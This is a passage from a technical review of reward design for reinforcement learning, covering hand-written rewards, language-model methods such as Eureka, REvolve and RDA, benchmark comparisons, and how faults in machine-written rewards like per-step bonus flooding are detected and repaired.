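The 10% figure is hypothetical, but it isn't unreasonably high. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote faulty rewards more often than that even for the easy layout, although a designer who watches trained agents would catch more of the faults.

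Assuming independence is less realistic, since most of those participants made the same mistake. If faults tend to occur together, the expected number is still nine, but the chance of having none is higher than 1 in 13,000. The calculation also applies to rewards written by a language model, using the fault rate measured in testing.

### Errors that later skills inherit

Mining a diamond in Craftax comes after up to nine earlier tasks, so a diamond skill built on all nine depends on ten rewards. With the same invented fault rate of 10% per reward, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fault in the reward for the wooden pickaxe could affect every later tool.

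CODE-SHARP produced a fault of this kind in its skill for killing an orc warrior, which sent the agent down to the dungeon before it had made a stone sword. Any later skill that included it would have had the same fault. The method later revised the skill so that the agent made the sword first, and the agent succeeded much more often.

Later skills reuse earlier ones, so they also inherit such repairs. A designer could avoid shared faults by writing out the full sequence of steps for every skill, but this creates more chances for mistakes. Bornemann and colleagues found that their language model made more errors when it had to list every earlier step than when it listed only the immediate ones.

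Machine-written skills inherit errors in the same way hand-written ones do, so inherited errors are a weak argument against hand-writing. They are still a good reason to test early skills thoroughly.

### Where the engineering goes instead

Some methods avoid writing a reward for each skill but rely on human work elsewhere. Voyager uses no reward functions or reinforcement learning. GPT-4 writes a short program for each task, runs it in the game, revises it in response to errors, and stores it in a library if it works. These programs can use ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. The commands rely on Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft character, which Bornemann and colleagues put at 13,000 lines.

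Mineflayer already existed, and it is the same size whether the agent learns ten skills or a thousand, so it is not comparable to 13,000 lines of reward code. But it works only for Minecraft, so a different game or a robot would need its own equivalent.

Voyager also avoids hand-written success tests by having a second GPT-4 agent judge whether each task is complete. The judge is sometimes wrong. In one case, it did not recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

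Bornemann and colleagues also say that the MineDojo agent trained on 33 years of annotated human gameplay, which is misleading. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos totaling 33 years, annotated only by the players' own commentary. They used 640,000 16-second clips, about four months of video, to train a model that scores how well a clip matches a sentence. The agent itself learned by reinforcement learning, and its dense reward was the model's score for how well the agent's latest 16 frames matched the task description.

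A reward of this kind needs no new code for each task. In the table above, it did about as well as the hand-written rewards, or better, on the cow, spider and zombie tasks, but much worse on the sheep tasks. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference overall, though a comparison of eight tasks could easily miss a real difference.

The approach also depends on many recordings of people playing. When the researchers used a general image-and-text model that had not been trained on Minecraft videos, the agent failed every attempt at all eight tasks. Few environments have millions of players who record themselves playing and describe what they are doing.

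Methods that train agents from scratch require less hand-written input, but they still require some. ELLM and OMNI, two earlier skill-discovery methods, rely on hand-written code that translates between game states and text. CODE-SHARP doesn't use such code, but it requires either the environment's source code or a description of the environment's starting state.

### Goals from a fixed vocabulary

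A person can also write rules that generate rewards, which avoids several of these difficulties. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) does this for XLand, a simulated 3D world of players, floors and coloured shapes. Its goals use a few basic relations, which are being near something, being on it, seeing it and holding it. Applying these relations and their negations to particular objects, players and floors gives about 200 yes-or-no conditions. Each goal has one or more options, each requiring several conditions to hold at once. For example, a player might meet a goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent while near a yellow sphere.

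The reward function for any such goal is

r(s) = max over options i of [min over conditions j of φᵢⱼ(s)]

Here φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if condition j of option i holds in state s, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if every condition in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option has all its conditions met. The agent receives a reward of 1 on every step where its goal holds.

With three options of three conditions each, there are 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, ways to write a goal. Many of these are equivalent, and some are trivial, such as "see a purple sphere or don't see a purple sphere", which rewards every policy equally. Stooke and colleagues still calculate more than 10¹⁸ distinct goals, which combine into more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

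In XLand, a few hand-written rules for basic relations can be combined to reward an enormous number of goals, most of which no designer thought of individually. Adding another goal takes no extra work, and if the code for the basic relations is correct, it is also correct in every combination.

Agents can learn from these sparse rewards too. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA on a later version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. There are so many partly because each task can have its own rules for transforming objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come near each other.

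Most random tasks were probably too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so the team selected tasks near the limit of its ability. To judge whether the agent could learn from a task, one method compared its score with that of a policy that did nothing. Another kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score. The team used no shaping rewards, although for the first four billion training steps the agent also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already trained on such tasks. Selecting tasks by difficulty partly addresses the problem with Minecraft's yes-or-no tests, because practice on easier tasks can provide some of the guidance that a dense reward would.

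The weakness is the fixed vocabulary, because no formula can express a goal that its basic conditions can't describe. Many of the 10¹⁸ goals also differ only in the objects they mention, which come in three colours and four shapes, so the number of goals is a poor measure of the number of different skills. Hughes and colleagues attribute the levelling-off of AdA's novelty partly to the limited richness of its tasks and partly to the size of its network.

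XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world version, has the same limit. It samples each task's goal from a fixed list of conditions and combines it with rules for changing objects, according to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because the simulator contains those rules, a program can work out the exact sequence of subgoals for every task. A designer could presumably use that sequence to shape rewards automatically.

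In these worlds, people built the environment and the vocabulary to fit each other. For an existing game such as Craftax, someone would have to choose the vocabulary, which requires much of the knowledge of possible skills that the designer is assumed not to have.

### One reward in a rich world

Skills may not need separate rewards. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a single reward in a sufficiently complex environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. They imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help, and build a company.

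Their best example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack and defence, without a separate objective for either. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of about its own strength, an advantage the pebble collector would lack.

If the hypothesis is right, open-ended learning needs richer environments more than additional rewards. But Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need. Limited experience was already a problem in the hunger-and-thirst experiments and for the Minecraft agents with only a success test. So even if the hypothesis is true, it could be of little use to a designer with a fixed training budget.

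Silver and colleagues also set aside the question of which environment would produce which abilities. A designer who wants a particular skill can't count on getting it or on being able to request it separately. If the single reward is slightly wrong, every ability the agent acquires serves the wrong goal.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* for keeping several objectives separate rather than combining them into one number. This might make conflicts between goals easier to handle, but it wouldn't supply a reward for a skill that nobody had listed.

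### The sense in which hand-writing fails

People can write good rewards for skills they have in mind, and a broad list of such rewards can train a capable agent. An agent pretrained on Craftax's own rewards and then fine-tuned came close to CODE-SHARP's agent on a set of benchmark tasks. But if a person writes each reward separately, the agent can earn reward only for skills that the person has thought of and had time to write rewards for. More training does not raise this limit. A goal grammar allows far more goals, but only those that its vocabulary can express.

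Hand-writing is also much more limited for dense rewards than for success conditions. A method that needed only a success condition for each skill, and had the agent practise the earlier steps first, would avoid most of the tuning that dense rewards need.

Automation can propose skills and write their rewards, but the rewards still need checking. At a 10% fault rate, about nine of every 90 rewards a language model writes will be faulty, and the model can write rewards faster than a person can check them.

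## Automating the reward for a task that is already chosen

Programs could search for rewards long before language models could write them. Singh and colleagues could try every candidate in their hunger-and-thirst grid because each reward was only four numbers. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of weights. Trying ten values for each of the eight weights in the Lunar Lander reward would take 100 million training runs.

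*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two more selective ways of searching for rewards. In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector used genetic programming to evolve a population of rewards, each represented as a small symbolic program. The search was flexible but needed many evaluations. AutoRL, from 2019, tuned reward components that people had defined beforehand. This made the search space much smaller but excluded any term that nobody had thought to define.

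A language model makes it practical to search over free-form programs because most of its proposals are at least sensible. If the task is to press a button, the model will probably include the distance from the robot's hand to the button in its first attempt. Random changes to a program might take thousands of attempts to produce that term.

### How Eureka works

Most later methods modify or compete with Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human-level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models*. Eureka starts from a sentence describing the task, the environment's source code with any existing reward removed, a language model that can write code, and a fitness function. The source code shows the model which variables it can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.

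The language model then independently writes a batch of 16 reward functions. Each is a Python program that returns the total reward and its separate components. Writing several protects against bugs. If half of all such programs crashed, the chance that all 16 did would be about 1 in 65,000.

Eureka trains a separate policy on each reward and keeps the reward whose policy has the highest fitness. The candidate rewards can produce very different policies. In one run from *A Bird's-Eye View*, the same model wrote eight rewards from the same prompt for making a simulated robot arm press a button, and all eight ran without errors. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Reading the code would not reliably have distinguished the good rewards from the bad ones.

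Eureka also gives the model written feedback on the reward's components to guide the next revision. In the button run, the winning reward had components for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it, and the feedback listed how each one changed during training. A component that hardly changes probably gives the agent nothing to learn from. When Ma and colleagues removed this feedback and left only the fitness, the average score on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

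Finally, the model writes 16 revisions of the best reward function to form the next batch. Each revision may change a weight, rewrite a component in a different mathematical form or add a new component. Eureka ran five such rounds and repeated the whole search five times, training 400 policies per task in total.

Eureka made the approach famous by reporting that its GPT-4-written rewards beat the benchmarks' hand-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since it corresponds to the 24 tasks on which Eureka did about as well or better. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the training settings had been tuned for the hand-written rewards, but it also had the advantage of 400 attempts at raising the measure used for the comparison.

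Two rounds of 16 rewards, with the second revising the first, beat a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts. On the tasks where the researchers tried it, starting Eureka from the hand-written reward beat both that reward and Eureka alone. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

### Templates or free code

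Language to Rewards, an earlier method from 2023, gives the language model much less freedom. The model is prompted once to turn the user's instruction into a templated description of the motion, and again to turn that description into weights for reward terms that people already wrote. A planner then computes the robot's movements directly from the reward, so no policy needs training, and a person can type a correction and see the result.

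This suits quick, interactive use, and a model that only sets weights has fewer ways to write a broken program, but it can also express fewer rewards. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Language to Rewards performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on complex ones such as controlling robot hands, even though its terms came from the hand-written rewards where possible.

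Text2Reward, from the same year, has the model write free-form code as Eureka does, but gives it a hand-written summary of the environment instead of the source code. In its interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained agent and says what to change. Most later methods also use free-form code.

### Greedy, population and tree search

Eureka's search is greedy. Each round builds only on the best reward from the previous round, so Eureka discards a low-scoring reward even if one more edit would have fixed it.

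REvolve keeps a population of rewards, divided into groups called islands that evolve separately. The language model either mutates one existing reward or combines two, and the new reward joins an island only if its fitness is at least the island's average. REvolve is meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure, so in its original form the fitness comes from people's preferences between pairs of videos.

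Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards in a tree, where each reward's children are revisions of it. To choose which reward to revise next, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

Q + λ × (√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v)

Q is a rescaled score reflecting the fitness of the child's reward and of the rewards descended from it. N counts how often the search has visited each point in the tree, and v is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. If the parent has had seven visits, the square root is about 2.0 for a child with one visit and 1.0 for a child with four, which makes the search more likely to return to less-visited branches. The weight λ shrinks over time, and the search gradually concentrates on rewards that have worked.

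RF-Agent also specifies the kind of edit. The model can change a reward's structure, change its weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of edits that led to the current reward, or write a deliberately different one.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual reward terms, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best reward, and an Evolver combines two good rewards. Early rounds favour the Explorer, and later rounds shift towards the other two.

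In the R²E paper's tests on six robot tasks, R²E outperformed RF-Agent, REvolve and Eureka. On a scale where the hand-written reward scores 1 and a bare success signal scores 0, R²E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. But most of this gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the hand-written reward did so badly that R²E scores about 8. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka.

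### Screening rewards before training

Training takes the most compute, so it would help to reject bad rewards beforehand. CARD stores examples of successful and failed behaviour from earlier rounds, and trains on a new reward only if that reward scores the successes higher than the failures. It also writes only one reward per round.

There is little evidence that screening helps. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wrote ten rewards per round for a racing game and trained on the five that agreed best with earlier judgements of which driving was better. They measured agreement using the same −1 to 1 score that Muslimani and colleagues had given their participants. They later found that the filter needed about 100 judgements to predict the better reward clearly more often than chance. The search had collected only ten judgements per round over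 four rounds, so the filter probably made little difference.

*A Bird's-Eye View* checked whether each candidate reward gave an expert robot a higher score than a robot acting at random. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. Rewards written by a current language model apparently pass such easy tests, and the differences that matter show up only in training.

### Changing more than the reward

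Sometimes no reward is enough, because the agent can't make sense of its observations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) introduces LIMEN, in which a language model writes both the reward and the program that turns the simulator's state into the agent's observations. LIMEN keeps the best pair found for each combination of observation size and reward complexity, so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

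On a grid-world task where the agent had to put one object next to another, searching over rewards alone reached 19% success, compared with 99% for searching over rewards and observations together. On a longer task with several rooms, the success rates were 1% and 85%. Observations that gave the objects' relative positions made these tasks much easier. On a task where a robot arm had to follow a moving target, searching over rewards alone reached 70%, compared with 45% for the joint search and 0% for searching over observations alone. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search made the observations needlessly complicated.

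In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) present RoboForge, which writes a reference motion for the robot to imitate and can revise both that motion and the reward. Fifty-seven raters gave its policies an average score of 3.97, compared with 2.10 for a Eureka-style method that revised only the reward. A version that never revised its reference motion scored 3.60, so most of the improvement came from having a motion to imitate.

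### Where the fitness comes from

*A Bird's-Eye View* calls a method *supervised* if its search uses the benchmark's score and *unsupervised* if it doesn't. Supervised search is simpler and its signal is usually more reliable, but somebody has to write the score, and it may leave out part of what they want.

In one example from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian et al., 2026), a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy delivered the package by throwing it. The paper's method, RDA, replaces the fitness score with scores from a vision-language model. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, it scores each video of the agent from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains its scores, and RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score.

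In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso against it. The judge scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and described the leaning. The model then rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. It also changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the weaker of the two hands' contact readings, so an agent that pushed with only one hand or its chest earned nothing for moving it.

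On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's scored 0.47, but Eureka's completed the tasks slightly more often. Another vision-language model scored how well the policies followed instructions, and it may share some of the judge's blind spots. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two methods were close, at 0.95 and 0.87. Lee and colleagues also report that RDA struggles when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

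The racing project had no fitness score either, because its instruction asked for an agent that won races, obeyed the rules and showed good sportsmanship. Its models compared trained agents in pairs, using video and driving data. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the comparisons into a ranking by giving each agent i a strength bᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

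These judgements agreed 74% of the time with those of people who knew the game, close to the 79% agreement among the people. Agreement fell to 63% with video alone.

Human feedback still made a large difference. In ten searches where a researcher commented on the best agent after each round, all ten final agents kept their collisions and time off the track within the limits set by GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent. When a language model wrote the comments, only three did. Three of the ten agents with human comments also finished higher than GT Sophy on average, although experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long period.

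LEARN-Opt, the method in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, derives the fitness measure from the task's description. A language model reads the description, proposes a measure of success, and writes code that computes it and ranks the candidate rewards. It does this three times, and the three resulting programs vote on the best reward.

The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small, cheap language model. LEARN-Opt's best reward was usually at least as good as Eureka's best. But the average run of either method did worse than the simulator's original reward on every task, so a user would have to run the search several times and pick the best result. The researchers had removed hand-written fitness measures from LEARN-Opt's search, but they still needed measures they had written themselves to make that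 choice.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

These methods use different language models, training algorithms and tasks, and each paper's method tends to perform best in its own experiments. *A Bird's-Eye View* therefore puts 14 published methods into one framework, called BIRD, where each method is a list of settings for the same loop. Methods that select rewards in the same way run the same selection code.

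The main experiment compared six of the 14 (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA) on 21 simulated robot tasks. Ten were tabletop tasks, five were classic control tasks such as making a simple figure hop, four involved assisting a person, such as by scratching an itch, and two required a humanoid to walk or crawl. R\* is a Eureka variant that also adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit judgements from programs the language model wrote.

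Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight rewards, except CARD's, which trained four. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method used the same training algorithm on a given benchmark. The researchers repeated each search five or ten times per task.

REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on the humanoid tasks, where RDA beat it. No other method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one would expect given that it used about a tenth of the training. This suggests that much of the extra training in the other methods improves performance only slightly.

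#### Most design choices make no clear difference

The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Using the saved version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward, rather than the final version.
- Summarising the feedback before the language model reads it.
- Using task success as the fitness.
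- Showing the model the last four turns of its own work.

The other 26 included several ideas that papers had presented as improvements, such as evolving rewards on separate islands, keeping a larger population and giving feedback on each component. These ideas may still help, because nine tasks are too few to detect small effects and a choice may matter only alongside others. REvolve, which did best, uses islands. Component feedback helped Eureka a good deal in 2023, but Eureka used GPT-4, a much weaker model that may have needed the feedback more.

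A related test compared ways of splitting 16 candidates across rounds. The split made no real difference on seven of ten tabletop tasks. On the three harder tasks, writing all 16 in one round did worst, so feedback seems to help mainly when the first attempts don't already solve the task.

#### A simple recipe comes out on top

The researchers also built a method of their own by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four tabletop tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five simple choices to RDA:

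- The model describes its design before writing the code.
- The search uses the policy version that scored highest on its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score.
- The judge sees data on the robot's state as well as images.
- The current best reward stays in place until another beats it.

ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's hand-designed reference reward instead of the judge's score.

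Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. The order held when the researchers left out the tasks they had used during development, so overfitting to those tasks is an unlikely explanation. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain, because the paper's text excludes REvolve from the supervised methods that ERA-U beats. Excluding one task that every method solved, older methods had the best average on seven of the remaining 20.

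It is also unclear which of the five additions matter. The lead over RDA rose from 0.01 to 0.21 between the last two configurations, but the final one changed the choice of policy version, turned off early stopping and used more training all at once. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that simple choices help a lot, and they expect further search to find better ones.

These results are for robot control with one language model writing the rewards. They are also measured by scores, and policies with high scores sometimes moved in ways that human raters found unnatural.

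### Better policies without a return to the reference reward

One might expect each round of revision to bring the reward closer to the one the benchmark's designers wrote. *A Bird's-Eye View* tested this with a measure called EPIC distance, which first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards. It then computes the correlation ρ between them over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

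distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7. The researchers took the sample from already competent policies, so the measure covers the situations a successful agent meets.

On the tabletop tasks, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9. The distance was about 0.3 for rewards from the racing project's method and 0.65 for random rewards. The language model's first attempt is therefore fairly close to the reference.

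After that, revision doesn't close the gap, and the average distance rose slightly for every method over five rounds. Of the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On the control tasks, only CARD's rewards moved closer, mostly because its first rewards for two of the tasks were little better than random. Distance also didn't predict benchmark score, with a correlation of −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on the other.

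Earlier papers had found something similar. Ma and colleagues reported that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the hand-written ones, and in the racing project a reward's similarity to GT Sophy's barely predicted how well the agent trained on it drove.

As in the hunger-and-thirst experiments, the search favours whichever reward a particular algorithm learns from best in a limited time. Later rounds mostly adjust the reward's weights, so they may improve learning without changing what is rewarded. A reward that trains a good policy may therefore not describe the task well, and a different algorithm or much longer training could reveal the mismatch.

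### What every method has to be given

The methods vary in how much they need to know about the environment and in who judges the agent.

| Method | Information about the environment | Judge of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Source code | Fitness function from the user |
| REvolve | Hand-written summary in code | People's preferences or a fitness function |
| LIMEN | Description and raw simulator state | Success measure from the user |
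| RDA | The simulated environment | Vision-language model |
| Racing project | Names and descriptions of variables | Models comparing pairs, plus a person's comments |
| LEARN-Opt | Description in words | Measures derived from the task text |

All of these methods also need a simulator or other environment to train in, a learning algorithm, enough computing power for repeated training, and a description of the task. The description is the only input that no method in the table replaces.

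In the reward design formula, the description determines the fitness function F, and the search varies only the reward R. In unsupervised methods, the user no longer supplies F, but the judge still scores the agent against the description. In the button run, for example, Eureka could change the rewards for reaching and pressing, but the loop gave it no way to propose opening a drawer. Even if it had, the 89% success rate on the button would not help decide whether drawers were worth learning, because scores under different descriptions aren't comparable.

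The task was chosen in advance even in the results that look like exceptions. RDA rewrites its subtasks, but only to express the same instruction more precisely, and their number stays fixed. The racing project produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted round corners, which nobody had trained an agent to do in that game, but a person had typed both requests. In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand spun a pen, but the researchers had decided that it should first learn to turn the pen to arbitrary positions and then to spin it.

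### Could one just supply a list of tasks?

The missing input is only a sentence describing the task, so someone could write a list of tasks, or have a language model write one, and run the loop on each task.

Running a separate reward search for each task would work for many purposes, and the compute required is not a decisive objection. In BIRD's humanoid experiments, one search took about 24 hours on one high-end GPU. CODE-SHARP found roughly ninety skills in a long run, and searching for rewards for that many tasks would take 3,600 trained policies and a little over 2,100 GPU-hours. That is a lot for a hobbyist but manageable for a well-funded laboratory, and simpler environments need far less.

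But the loop treats each task separately, returning one reward and one specialist policy per task, so 90 searches produce 90 specialists rather than one agent that can be told which skill to perform. More importantly, an agent that starts from scratch may be unable to learn a hard task. When Ma and colleagues trained a hand from scratch on Eureka's pen-spinning reward, it never completed a turn. With the same reward, a hand that had already learned to reposition the pen spun it many times in a row. A list of tasks therefore has to be in a workable order, and the agent needs some way to use what it learned from earlier tasks in later ones.

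The right order for the tasks depends on what the agent can already do, which nobody knows when writing the list. The fixed curriculum in the Voyager experiments had the same weakness. A language model could update the list after each search, dropping tasks that proved impossible and adding ones the agent had just become able to learn. But the system would then be choosing which skills to reward instead of taking the list as an input, and it would need a standard for choosing well.

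## Faults in machine-written rewards and the tests that reveal them

A language model can write a faulty reward for any task, no matter how the task was chosen. Different faults often produce different patterns in the training data, which can help a developer decide what to fix.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for these patterns mainly in small grid worlds. One, DoorKey-8×8, is a version of the earlier key-and-door example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote each reward as a Python function that could read the agent's position, what it was carrying and a short text description of the latest event.

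Without shaping, agents reached the goal in 2.3% of episodes. With rewards that the model wrote in one attempt, the average was 58.3%, but the standard deviation over ten runs was 47 points, so most runs probably ended close to 0% or 100%. Luck in training explains little of this variation, because ten agents trained on one of these rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

Forty-nine rewards that had needed revision, including some for simulated robots, were labelled by their main fault. In 23 of them, a bonus accumulated without the agent completing the task. In 17, the model that wrote the reward had misread the environment's interface, and in one the shaping was too weak. The other eight were mixed or unclear. Misreadings were the main problem in the grid worlds, and accumulating bonuses were for the robots.

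### Rewards that accumulate without task completion

One reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting these bonuses and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this fault *reward flooding*.

In the training data, flooding appears as high reward with little success. After a trial run of 500 episodes, the researchers' program raised a warning if

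mean reward per episode > 0.5 and success rate < 0.2

At 0.02 per step, an agent passes the first threshold after 26 steps forward.

In one run, the model's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, the bonus for holding the key forever is worth as much as a goal reward of one point. The success rate in the trial run was 29%.

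The model removed the repeated bonus and rewarded progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. It then increased the one-time bonuses and rewarded more exploration, which raised success to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for going 60 steps without progress. After full training, the agent succeeded in 99% of episodes.

The reward-hacking warning depends on a meaningful success rate. Two of the simulated robots, a runner and a hopper, had no yes-or-no test of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero even when rewards reached about 2,000. It therefore reported reward hacking in every round, and the model removed useful reward terms in response. A replacement check for whether total reward was falling or had stalled stopped the false alarms, but the revised rewards still did not clearly beat the model's first attempts. The hopper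 mostly needed longer training. With the same total number of episodes, its standard reward reached a score of 882, compared with 525 for the original revision method.

### Misread interfaces

In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but the model sometimes got the action numbers wrong. It also wrote rewards that used fields the environment did not provide.

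Reward code that refers to an invented field can run without an error. In one published reward, the model wrote code that uses a default value when a field is missing. The agent would never receive a bonus written this way for an invented field.

Misreadings don't produce a distinctive pattern in training. If a bonus never triggers, reward and success may both stay low. If it triggers on the wrong action, reward may rise without success, as in flooding. Reading the code is therefore a better test for misreadings, and a language model can help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all 17 misreadings in the set of 49 rewards, but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding.

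The obvious fix is better documentation. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model a full list of fields and the meaning of every action. In an automatic check, none of the first or final rewards used an undocumented field or an invalid action number, but this check would not catch a valid number used with the wrong meaning.

Giving the model more information does not always help. On KeyCorridor, a task set in rooms along a corridor, removing the text about recent events raised the average success rate from 55% to 87%. The suspected cause is that the text led the model to write overly specific rules. But each version had only five runs, and the results with the text varied widely.

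### Shaping too weak to guide the agent

If bonuses are too small or too hard to reach, the agent gets little guidance. The program warned of weak shaping if

mean reward per episode < 0.1 and success rate < 0.1

The usual fix is to raise the one-time bonuses or add a reward for an earlier step. The fault seems rare, with only one clear case in 49, but removing this warning from the revision process cut success on DoorKey from 93% to 64% over three runs.

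That result may be mostly noise. The researchers also removed a third warning, for stalled learning, and success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. Yet this warning needs more than 1,000 episodes of data, so it could never have appeared after a 500-episode trial. If removing an inactive warning can coincide with a 53-point drop, three runs are too few to show what the other warnings do. They are also too few to show that removing the warning about reward hacking improved success on KeyCorridor, which rose from 71% to 100%.

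Low reward and low success can also mean that the task is too hard for the agent. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. No method, including a hand-written reward, reached 1% success, so increasing the bonuses is unlikely to be enough.

### How much the diagnosis helps

Revising the rewards up to three times raised success from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor. Agents trained on the one-shot rewards for the same total number of episodes reached 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor, so longer training alone does not explain the gains.

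The gains may not have come from the warnings either, because the revision prompt also contained a fixed list of common faults. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately, with about ten runs of each version.

| What the model received after each trial | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
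| The same, plus warnings about the current reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list accounts for about two-thirds of the gain over bare numbers on DoorKey and four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The remaining differences of 10 and 16 points could be due to chance.

The repair of the key-holding bonus supports this reading. The success rates after its three trials were 29%, 67% and 78%. By the published thresholds, these were all too high to trigger either of the two active warnings, so the model repaired the reward without a warning. It did have the fixed list, which included an instruction not to add bonuses for every step.

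If a general list is enough, the first prompt could include it. In a stricter experiment, that prompt contained the full interface documentation and advice on avoiding common faults. The researchers then compared each first reward with its revised version, using three language models.

| Model and task | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
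| Claude Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest improvement was for Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision helped in four runs and made no difference in the other six.

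A simple search also did as well as diagnosis. Haiku wrote two rewards, and the program kept the better one and tried two revisions of it without using the warnings. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, this search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages are higher than Haiku's with diagnosis, though again the differences could be due to chance.

A list of known faults is therefore worth including in the first prompt, since adding it takes almost no effort. Automatic warnings are also easy to add, but there is little evidence that they help much once the model has the list.

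### Plausible but causally irrelevant terms

A reward term can sound relevant without helping the agent succeed. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards for 20 tasks performed by a pair of simulated robot hands. Of the rewards Eureka generated, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal and another 10.4% let the agent score highly without completing the task. For URDP, a similar method that also tunes the rewards' weights statistically, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%.

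In one task, the hands had to lift a pot, and the language model included the pot's speed in the reward. The speed fluctuated rapidly as the hands touched the pot, so it gave the agent a noisy signal even though it is clearly relevant to lifting. Reward and success both stayed near zero throughout training.

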